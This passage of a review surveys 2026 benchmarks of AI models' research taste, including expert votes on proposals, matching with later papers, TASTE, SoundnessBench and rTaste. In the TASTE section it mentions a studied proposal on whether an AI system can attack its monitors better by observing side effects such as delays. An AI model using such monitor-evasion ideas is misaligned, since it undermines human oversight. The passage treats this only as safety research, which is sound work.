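Carrying out the ideas took more than 4,000 hours of researchers' time, which is why few studies do it. Agents could reduce that time. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), each model wrote and ran 50 of its own ideas, and the best of the 50 beat the existing solution. But the best of 50 is weak evidence of how good a typical idea is. GPT-5 also completed far fewer of its experiments than two Claude models did, so the results again depend partly on coding ability.

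### Expert votes on newer models

Experts clearly prefer proposals from newer models to those from older ones. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers, who compared pairs of AI proposals without knowing which systems had written them. The systems were 14 models working alone and five agent programs, each running on two different models. For each task, a system received the titles and abstracts of the works a real paper cites, but not the paper itself, and had to propose a new method. The experts judged overall quality by choosing the idea they would rather invest their own time and resources in.

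Chen and colleagues turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294 points, and GPT-4o, released about a year and a half earlier, had 830. By the usual chess formula, that gap means GPT-5.1 would win about 94 percent of contests between them, counting a draw as half a win. Running a model inside an agent program, or scaffold, also affected its rating. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 177 points inside one called AI-Researcher, but scored lower inside the other four than on its own.

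Individual votes were unreliable. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8 percent of the time. But the ranking was much more stable, and votes from a random half of the experts produced almost the same order.

A steady ranking shows that experts share preferences, but these may have little to do with whether an idea works. In Ideation Arena, experts preferred detailed proposals. The top ones contained formulas, algorithms and full experimental plans, while the weakest read like abstracts. When two systems had similar ratings, the longer proposal won 55.8 percent of the time on overall quality, and adjusting for length noticeably changed the ranking. The AI ideas in the 2024 study were about 30 percent longer than the human ones, so length may have helped them too. It probably doesn't explain their lead in novelty, because length affected novelty less than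 any other quality in Ideation Arena.

Ideation Arena contains no human-written ideas, and nobody carried out the AI ones. It therefore shows that models have become better at writing proposals that experts like, but not whether those proposals are as good as a researcher's.

### Do models propose what researchers go on to do?

Another way to judge ideas is to compare them with the work that researchers later publish. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which are models that learn to predict how an environment will change. Agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature collected from these areas up to the end of 2025. *IdeaTaste* then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

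The comparison has two parts. Citation matching measures how far a proposal and a paper draw on the same earlier work. For idea matching, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checks which of these agree with the most similar documents on the other side. The score is

$$M = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

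Here $H$ is the set of 2026 papers, and $m_i(h)$ is 1 if at least one proposal agrees with paper $h$ under heading $i$ and 0 otherwise. The share of 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper under that heading is $p_i$, and the weight $w_i$ is larger when $p_i$ is smaller. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28 percent share a problem with another paper but only 4 percent share an approach. The weights are 1.8 and 4.6, so matching a paper's approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching its problem.

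People don't match one another closely either. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other, idea matching was only 11 to 14 percent, depending on the area. The agents reached about 18 percent of the human level on ideas and 26 percent on citations. Neither giving the agents more information about the area nor making the groups of proposals up to 17 times larger helped much.

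Part of this gap may exist because the agents could search only the literature up to 2025, while researchers writing in 2026 could respond to that year's new models and results. But the four models released in the summer of 2026 or later, which may have been trained on some of the 2026 papers, matched fewer human ideas than the two older models did.

The agents matched human papers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches or plans. For example, some language models are made up of many "experts", only a few of which work on any given word, and moving experts in and out of fast memory causes delays. To address this, a 2026 paper retrained the router, the component that chooses the experts, to reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was to leave the language model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Another proposal from the same AI was to retrain the router.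 Both are reasonable responses to the problem, but only the second matches the paper's approach.

A coarser comparison gives a smaller gap. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) checked how many of the following year's frontier keywords appeared in new ideas. AI ideas covered 28.5 percent of them, and human papers that built on the same earlier work covered 36.5 percent, so the AI ideas reached 78 percent of the human level. Naming next year's topics is easier than finding the specific methods people will use.

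Repetition is less of a problem than it was in 2024, at least when the agents are well organised. IdeaTaste measures how much of each proposal's idea is missing from similar proposals in the group. When the newest model, K2 Horizon, was given only an area to work in, it scored between 38 and 66 percent, compared with 84 to 88 percent for the human papers. When its agents had assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, it scored between 78 and 85 percent. Its ideas became more varied but hardly any closer to the human ones.

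### Does matching penalise original ideas?

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper might be a bad idea or a good one that everybody overlooked, but matching counts both as failures. Researchers also choose projects partly according to fashion, funding and the equipment they have. Matching treats those choices as the right ones, so a model with better judgment than the whole field would get a low score.

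Zhong and colleagues tested this objection with a blind review. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the AI proposals matched a human paper.

| Average rating | 2026 papers | AI proposals with a match | AI proposals without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
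| Overall | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The ratings only partly support this. Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals would contribute about as much as the matched ones and gave them nearly the same overall score. The clear differences are in feasibility and expected success, which reviewers had to guess because nobody has done the work. The execution study found that such guesses can be badly wrong.

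The comparison is also uneven because a paper usually reports an idea that has already been carried out, and many ideas that fail never become papers. The blinding was weaker than in 2024, too. Reviewers correctly labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, though they mislabelled 39 percent of the human papers. Any distrust of AI writing could have lowered the proposals' scores.

Reviewers may also undervalue unusual ideas, whoever writes them. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than about whether it was new. If the IdeaTaste reviewers had similar preferences, they would have marked down the kind of proposal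 the objection is about. Carrying out the research in a random sample of the unmatched proposals would test this.

However, it isn't clear that models' ideas are unusually original. Reviewers in 2024 rated them more novel than human ideas, but Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 AI agents whose research was rigorous but less novel than people's. Evans found that models with step-by-step reasoning explored a wider range of hypotheses than those without it. But no model proposed unprompted that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

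IdeaTaste's results for individual models are a stronger reason not to treat matching as a measure of quality, because reviewers gave the lowest rating to the model that matched the most human ideas. That model, Llama 4 Scout, was the oldest and scored 22.5 overall, far below the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, yet it received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. Reviewers preferred its proposals to the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. One possible explanation is that a vague proposal can share a problem and a motivation with many papers without containing a workable plan. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, so the exact scores are uncertain.

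Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. IdeaTaste therefore provides little evidence about the best ideas AI can produce.

### Better designs, but not better questions

Hall and Myers' SnyderBench compares AI proposals with Jim Snyder's papers on American politics, and it includes leading models up to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model wrote 15 proposals after reading summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. For each pair, graders chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about an important question if nobody yet knew the answer.

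Older models usually proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Such states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what the policy did. Models released in 2026 instead looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. A standard example is comparing districts where a party barely won an election with those where it barely lost.

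An AI model can be much better at designing studies than at choosing research questions. Graders preferred the designs of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to Snyder's 93 percent of the time, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the results. But no OpenAI model won more than half of the comparisons on the value of the question, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on these than some cheaper models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 had clearly better questions than Snyder's.

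The choice of human papers probably exaggerates the gap between the models' results on questions and on designs. Hall and Myers used highly cited papers, and a paper is often highly cited because other researchers think its question is important. Many of the papers are also decades old, and standards for research design have risen since then. So Snyder's work is an unusually hard standard for questions and an easier one for designs. Compared with ordinary recent papers, the models might do better on questions and worse on designs.

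The human graders disagreed about which questions were good, so Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. But the grading was blind, so this could have influenced the graders only if they guessed who wrote each question. If the grades had been random, every model would have won about half the time, but most won less often. The graders therefore seem to share some standard, although it may come mainly from the AI graders.

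SnyderBench does not necessarily contradict IdeaTaste, where agents came closer to people on problems than on approaches. IdeaTaste measures agreement, and even human papers agree more often on problems. "Design" also means different things in the two fields, since a good design in empirical political science often applies a known technique to a new case, while in machine learning the approach is often the new invention. The best runs in TasteVal also mostly combined published methods rather than inventing new ones. Models may be better at using established methods than at the parts of research that have none, but this is only a guess because SnyderBench and IdeaTaste differ in so many ways.

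SnyderBench's graders judged the designs only on paper, like the reviewers in 2024. A natural experiment that looks convincing in a proposal can fail when a researcher finds that the records are incomplete or that the districts on either side of the line already differed.

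## Can models tell which research proposals are worth pursuing?

A model that judged proposals well would be useful even if people wrote all of them, because laboratories have more ideas than they can try. Judging proposals is a separate skill from writing them. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, a researcher picked better-rated ideas from an agent's pool than the agent did. Judging proposals is also a broader skill than predicting an experiment's outcome, because the judge has to consider whether the question matters and whether the plan could answer it.

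Researchers have tested this skill against the opinions of specialists, the scores of conference reviewers, and the later record of published papers.

### Agreeing with safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers, who study the risks from AI systems and how to reduce them. Much of this research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so often no experiment can settle which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* therefore treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers.

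Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It was first given 93 project proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic, each meant to take one or two people four months. From these, the model inferred research questions that might have prompted them, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. The model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by the same model, left three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all. One of them would test whether an AI system can attack its monitors more effectively when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

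Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To check these judgments, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

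| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

With all confidence levels combined, the researchers agreed with the other pair about as often as chance would predict, both before and after discussion. Agreement was clearly higher than chance only among researchers who still felt sure after the discussion.

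Recordings of the discussions show why agreement was so low. In 23 percent of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about something not yet known, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In another 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but two good researchers can still disagree about what is unknown or how to weigh the criteria.

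For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. The two proposals address the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in 74. The right answer for each pair is the proposal that the confident researcher preferred.

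### How far models are from the human score

Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these answers 77 percent of the time. They could not measure this directly for every pair of proposals, because if the proposals answered different questions, often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. So they took each proposal's score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, chosen at random, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. This adds noise, because if a generous marker scored the weaker proposal and a strict one scored the stronger, the method could record a disagreement that neither would have expressed. After dropping ties, they could check 85 pairs of proposals this way.

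The more common method counts only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83 percent, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. One researcher reading both proposals would probably get somewhat more than 77 percent, but 50 pairs are too few to estimate how much more.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent. None of the other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders at general agentic work, did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 was also the only model that did better with more thinking both when it compared proposals side by side and when it scored them one at a time. Its accuracy on the side-by-side comparisons rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 60 percent at its highest.

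On the 74 pairs of proposals that answer different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 percent. If both figures come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answer the same question, fewer than the nine expected from guessing. The likely reason is that it preferred whichever proposal answered the question more directly. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on this. Even so, the models' written justifications suggest that the question drove 42 percent of their predictions on same-question pairs, compared with 5 percent on the rest. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

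So part of the gap comes from applying the wrong standard, which a better prompt might fix. But the model's 69 percent comes from the more favourable part of a small test, and it is still below the researchers' 79 percent agreement on different-question comparisons, measured before the limit on repeated proposals was applied.

Providing examples of the researchers' past preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' justifications show that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. This may raise a model's score without improving its judgment of new kinds of proposals.

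Being newer did not help either. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both came out after Fable 5, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored within the range that guessing could produce. Among the models they tested, general progress in AI had not improved results on TASTE, though it has steeply raised the compute multiplier on TasteVal.

### Did anyone have enough time?

Some readers of the TASTE study objected that neither the researchers nor the models had time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals alone and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models produced at most a few thousand tokens per judgment and could not search the web. A supervisor deciding how to spend four months of someone's time would at least look up related work, and in 9 percent of the disagreements one researcher had not known about relevant earlier research.

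The objection weakens any claim about the limits of human or machine judgment, but more time may not change the gap. Researchers with a day per proposal would misread fewer of them, but they would still have different expectations about untested techniques. A model with a day and a search engine might improve more than the researchers, or it might only write a longer argument for the same choice.

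The comparison also favours people in other ways. The researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. The benchmark keeps only pairs on which a researcher felt sure. Without that filter, the researchers barely agreed with one another, so they would have had no lead over the models. Opus 4.6 had also already filtered out the proposals that looked weak to a language model, so the remaining differences were partly ones it had missed, and similar models may miss them too. TASTE therefore shows that single models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals, on pairs that at least one researcher found clear.

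### Spotting an unsound plan

Conference reviews provide labels for many more proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from overall merit. It keeps papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. It labels those with an average soundness score of at least 3 as sound and those with at most 2 as unsound, and drops the rest.

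A language model then turned each paper back into a proposal, keeping the hypothesis and the planned experiments almost word for word but leaving out the results. After a check against the original papers, 1,099 proposals remained, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

A proposal is sound, in the sense used here, if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis, even if the proposal is dull or the hypothesis turns out to be wrong. In the multilingual data-selection project, a plan to test a filter by comparing filtered German with unfiltered Zulu would be unsound, however good the filter was.

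Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, judged every proposal. On average they approved 91.8 percent of the sound ones and 74.0 percent of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then repeated the test with a stricter prompt, which told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified. These are some of the results:

| Model | Unsound approved, ordinary prompt | Sound approved, ordinary prompt | Unsound approved, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
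|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt made models reject more of everything. To see whether it also helped them tell the two groups apart, imagine giving a model one sound and one unsound proposal. If it approves only one of them, that is its choice, and otherwise it tosses a coin. If it approves a share $a_s$ of sound proposals and a share $a_u$ of unsound ones, it chooses the sound one with probability

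$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_s - a_u}{2}$$

By this measure, the average model scores 58.9 percent with the ordinary prompt and 58.2 percent with the strict one. The wording changed how readily the models approved proposals, but on average it did not improve their ability to distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Among individual models, GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6 percent to 50 under the strict prompt because it rejected everything, while Opus 4.6 rose from 62.7 to 69.3. A laboratory using a model as a filter would have to calibrate that particular model on proposals with known answers.

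A filter this weak saves little work. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound. With the ordinary prompt, an average model would pass about 18 sound proposals and 59 unsound ones, raising the share of sound proposals only from 20 to 24 percent. The strict prompt would raise it to 31 percent but reject 13 of the 20 sound proposals.

### Does the approval bias come from the labels?

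ICLR reviewers had read the whole paper, so a disappointing result may have lowered their soundness scores. The models did not see the results, so they could not be expected to catch a weakness that appeared only there. Ho and colleagues checked this by having 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone. Models approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers called unsound. Hidden results don't explain the bias, because that rate is about the same as the 65.3 percent for proposals that the ICLR reviewers called unsound.

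The published percentages also allow a rough comparison between models and people. They imply that the researchers and the ICLR reviewers agreed on about 80 percent of the 327 proposals. By the same formula, the researchers would choose the proposal that the reviewers rated sound about 75 percent of the time, and the average model would do so 59 percent of the time. These figures are close to the 77 and 60 percent on TASTE, which used a different field and different judges. However, only one researcher read each proposal, and Ho and colleagues do not claim to have found the limit of human performance.

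Ho and colleagues tested several other explanations for the bias. Contamination is an unlikely cause, because models that could not have seen the 2026 papers in training approved about as many unsound proposals. Instruction training is not the only cause, since a version of Qwen3.5 without it behaved much like the version with it. Larger Qwen3.5 models approved more sound proposals but also more unsound ones. An agent that consulted the research literature still approved 65.7 percent of the unsound proposals in the comparison, even after the researchers raised its threshold for approval.

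The models do respond to what a proposal contains. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. The faults it misses are subtler, and these are also the most likely to remain in a proposal from a competent researcher or a recent model.

### Predicting which papers the field will cite

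TastyBench tests whether models can predict which ideas other researchers will take up. Mahajan and colleagues collected 200 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over the first 15 months.

For each paper, a language model wrote a paragraph describing its core idea but not its results. Other models compared these descriptions in pairs, and Mahajan and colleagues turned the choices into an Elo ranking. The taste score is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by citations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

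Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 performed about equally poorly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue, which would bring the most citations, or which had gained citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 only when it was given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

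Those models came out more than a year after the papers and had probably been trained on text about some of them, which should have made the task easier. But the choice of papers made it harder, because all 38 had attracted attention and dealt with closely related problems. A model might be able to tell a promising algorithm from a hopeless one and still be unable to rank 38 fairly successful ones. The result is evidence against the models of late 2025 having exceptional taste, but it doesn't show that their taste was worse than a typical researcher's, because no researcher took the test.

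*Proof of Time* (2026) also checks models' judgments against what happened later. The models receive evidence from before a cut-off date, so researchers can repeat the test as new papers appear, when the models cannot yet have read the answers.

### What citations leave out

Citation counts depend on the finished paper as well as the idea. If one group tests an idea carefully and releases working code while another tests the same idea badly, the first paper will get more citations, even though the two proposals deserved the same rating.

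Citation counts also depend on the size of the audience. A modest improvement to a method that thousands of people use can get more citations in a month than the best paper on a neglected problem gets in a year. Researchers may cite a paper because it describes the standard method to beat, or because they think it is wrong. A well-designed experiment that shows a popular approach doesn't work could save other laboratories months of effort and still get few citations, since people who drop an approach have less reason to write about it. A 15-month count also misses ideas whose value becomes clear later.

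Citations nevertheless carry some information about quality, because researchers build on work they find useful. Mahajan and colleagues chose citation velocity partly because they expected it to favour improvements that many others could quickly adopt, and partly because they wanted a measure that didn't need experts. A ranking by citations is therefore a reasonable, if noisy, guide to short-term influence within a single field, but a much worse guide to which field deserves the effort.

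### Has a trained judge learned quality or popularity?

Citations are attractive for training because citation databases can supply far more pairs than researchers can produce by hand, and with almost no work. Judging by the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the ten TASTE researchers spent about 90 hours in total on 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on citation data to judge research in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. In a comparison of related tests, Ho and colleagues describe the task as predicting impact from a paper's title and abstract, with later citations or the publication venue as the right answer. Judging a proposal is a different task, because an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, so a model can learn to recognise impressive results without learning to tell whether a plan is promising.

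Even with the results removed, such a judge could do well by learning what is popular. If a paper about AI agents gathers 60 citations and an equally good one about an obscure problem in optimisation gathers 20, because more people work on agents, the judge learns to prefer papers about agents. It will then predict citations accurately for as long as agents stay popular. Comparing only papers from the same field and month would remove the crudest differences of this kind, but some topics are also more popular than others within a field.

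Accuracy at predicting citations doesn't show whether a model recognizes quality or popularity, because recognizing either would raise its score. One way to separate them is to test the model on pairs where quality and popularity favor different papers, such as a careful paper on an unpopular topic and a weak one on a popular topic. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they checked their outcome predictor's accuracy on pairs where simple shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Another way is to use labels that don't depend on citations. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE this way to test models that have learned research judgment from other data. If training on citations also raised a model's score on TASTE or SoundnessBench, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than what is popular.

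The distinction matters most if a laboratory uses the judge to train another model to write proposals. That model will learn to write whatever scores well, so if the judge rewards fashionable topics, it will write more proposals about them. A judge trained on experimental outcomes carries less of this risk, but it needs results that someone has already measured, so it cannot identify which unmeasured questions deserve attention.

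### Where the tests agree and conflict

TASTE, SoundnessBench and TastyBench all find that models without special training judge proposals poorly. In TASTE and SoundnessBench, the two tests that allow a comparison with people, models are right about 60 percent of the time on cases where people are right about 75 percent of the time. These two results are more convincing together than alone because the tests have different weaknesses. TASTE has few pairs and few judges, but its researchers scored the same proposals that the models saw. SoundnessBench has over a thousand proposals, but most of its labels come from people who had read the finished papers.

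SoundnessBench and TASTE give conflicting evidence on whether better models judge proposals better. On SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 scored 69.6 percent on the pairwise measure under the ordinary prompt, against 52.2 percent for the much older GPT-4o. On TASTE, newer models have shown no consistent improvement. One possible reason is that soundness has rules a model can learn from textbooks and published reviews, such as using a fair comparison and keeping test data out of training. The value of a safety project depends more on beliefs about future AI systems, and the researchers themselves disagree about those. That explanation would fit SnyderBench, where models became much better at designing political science studies than at choosing their questions. But SoundnessBench and TASTE tested mostly different models, which could also explain the contrast.

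A test's format also limits which faults it can reveal. TASTE makes a model choose between two proposals, so it doesn't penalize a model that would approve both. SoundnessBench shows one proposal at a time, which exposes that weakness. A laboratory needs both abilities, since it has to rank its proposals and also notice when none of them is good enough.

The most basic conflict among the three tests is over what makes a proposal good. A sound study of a minor question should do well with the ICLR reviewers but badly on citations, while a flawed paper that opens up a popular topic may do the reverse. A low score on one test therefore doesn't imply a low score on another, and an average of all three would have no clear meaning. Researchers could use SoundnessBench to measure how much the standards differ. Its oldest papers have had since 2022 to gather citations, and those counts could be compared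 with the reviewers' scores and the experts' judgments of the same proposals.

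## How well do models choose and run their own research?

TASTE and SoundnessBench end before anyone carries out the proposals, so they can check a model's choice only against someone else's opinion. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had models propose small experiments, forecast their outcomes, and rank them. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. Laboratories normally run only the ideas that look best, so they don't learn whether a rejected one would have been better.

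### Five experiments from one paper

Six models each read seven papers on natural language processing. The papers had all come out in August or September 2026, so the models could find little follow-up work to repeat. The models received the text, images of the pages and the code, but no suggested question or direction. Each model worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team of four copies, in which two drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth chose the final five. One of the 84 attempts produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. The other 83 produced five experiments each, or 415 in all.

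Every proposal had to state a hypothesis and a result that would count as a pass. For one paper, for example, several attempts included a proposal to test whether a language model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Most of these proposals set the pass mark at a difference of 5 percentage points. After finalizing its five proposals, the model estimated the probability that each would pass and ranked them by how worthwhile they were.

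Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then implemented each experiment without seeing the forecasts or the name of the model that had proposed it. Each implementation could use one GPU for up to 45 minutes. Kanke deleted the results that came with the code and reran it on a new machine, which produced a number for 412 of the 415 experiments. As with TasteVal's fixed Coder, the proposing model's programming skill couldn't lower its score.

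Three language models audited the results. An experiment was sound if it followed its plan and its evidence was valid, and valuable if its median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. An experiment was new if neither of two other language models found close earlier work.

### What the models proposed

Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. The four larger models averaged about three such experiments out of five, while the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, averaged about one out of five.

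Poor execution doesn't explain the smaller models' results. GPT-6 Luna ran sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but designed them less well. Only 38 percent of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74 percent of Sol's.

The larger models' main weakness was that many of their ideas were obvious. Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44 percent of the proposals matched an experiment on one of these lists. Three model reviewers judged that 66 percent of the experiments built on the paper, 24 percent checked one of its claims and 5 percent opened a new direction. One paper described a faster method of generating text and argued that it was correct. All eight attempts by the larger models began with the same check of that argument.

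The reviewers judged that 126 experiments went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Of these, 73 (58 percent) were also sound, valuable and new, compared with 42 percent of the remaining experiments, so the less obvious ideas were at least as good as the rest. Part of the difference may be due to which models proposed them, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the 126. But the reviewers recommended a larger study more often for experiments by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a laboratory might reasonably prefer proposals from either pair of models.

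The share of a model's experiments that pass their own tests is a weak measure of its judgment, because some models set stricter tests than others. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the whole confidence interval to clear the pass mark, and 25 percent of their sound experiments passed. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 usually compared a single estimate with the mark, and 52 percent of theirs passed. In the experiment on prediction errors, three attempts used a pass mark of 5 points and passed, while a fourth used 8 points and failed. The reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

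For every five experiments, working as a team added an average of 0.7 that were sound, valuable and new, but the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.5, so the gain may be due to chance. Teamwork also raised the average cost of proposing and running five experiments from about $15 to $24.

### Whether the models knew which experiments were best

The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. A baseline that predicted for every experiment the pass rate observed on the other six papers scored 0.240, so the models' forecasts had about a fifth less error.

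A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, forecast almost as well as the model that had designed the experiments. The designer's Brier score was better by 0.006, with an interval that includes zero, so its reading, searching and planning had given it no measurable advantage. This may be partly because each plan had to be complete enough for a separate programmer to carry out, and so contained most of the information the designer had.

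The Brier scores of different models are hard to compare because some models set much easier tests than others. If a fraction $r$ of a model's experiments pass, someone who always forecasts $r$ has a Brier score of

$$r(1-r)^2 + (1-r)r^2 = r(1-r)$$

This is 0.16 when 20 percent pass but 0.25 when half do. The last column gives this score for each model:

| Model | Share that passed | Brier score of its forecasts | Score for always forecasting that share |
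|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

Most of GPT-6 Astra's large apparent lead over Opus 5.5 in forecasting comes from the tests each model set. Relative to the last column, Astra reduced the error by 25 percent and Opus 5.5 by 20 percent. GPT-6 Luna would have done better by giving every experiment the same 29 percent chance, although it could not have known that figure in advance.

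When a laboratory can run only one of the five experiments, rankings matter more than forecasts. The experiment the model ranked highest was the one the auditors valued most in 38 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, with the highest-ranked experiment ahead by 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47 percent of attempts.

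The models tended to write their obvious ideas first. The first experiment they wrote was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61 percent of attempts, compared with 35 percent for the fifth. Their first choices also passed more often than their last choices, at 47 percent compared with 29 percent. This looks like a preference for safe experiments.

The models knew, though, that all five experiments would run regardless of the rankings. A model might rank more carefully if its ranking determined how a budget was spent. Kanke proposes studying this next, giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

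### How far to trust the labels

Language models produced all the labels in rTaste, and no human researcher judged or competed. In one check, Kanke had another model plant a known defect in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten and raised no false alarms about the originals. They agreed moderately on research value, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was only 0.09 to 0.32 on whether the code followed the plan.

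The label "sound" also depends partly on which model programmed the experiment. The auditors found 18 percent of the experiments implemented by Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3 percent of those implemented by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models worked on different papers, which may explain some of the difference.

The value labels are the bigger concern. Models did little better than guessing at judging safety proposals in TASTE. The rTaste auditors had an easier job because they could see the results, but they also ranked obvious follow-ups higher. If this is a bias, a model with better taste than the auditors would get a lower score for its first choices. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test. Human judges therefore need to confirm the finding that models rank their experiments poorly.

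### Correcting a researcher's mistakes

Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) compares the next step Claude proposed with the one a researcher took, at points where the researcher had gone wrong. Proposing a next step requires no code, so the comparison is about judgment. It is also closer to everyday research than a contest between finished proposals, because most decisions in a project are about what to do after the latest result.

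Testing Claude only on decisions the researcher got wrong gives it a large advantage. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and gets 80 right, while a model would get 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the researcher's 20 mistakes, the model would choose well 12 times, so it would beat the researcher on 60 percent of the test and could never do worse. But it would also choose badly on 32 of the other 80 decisions, so a laboratory that always followed the model would correct 12 mistakes and make 32 new ones.

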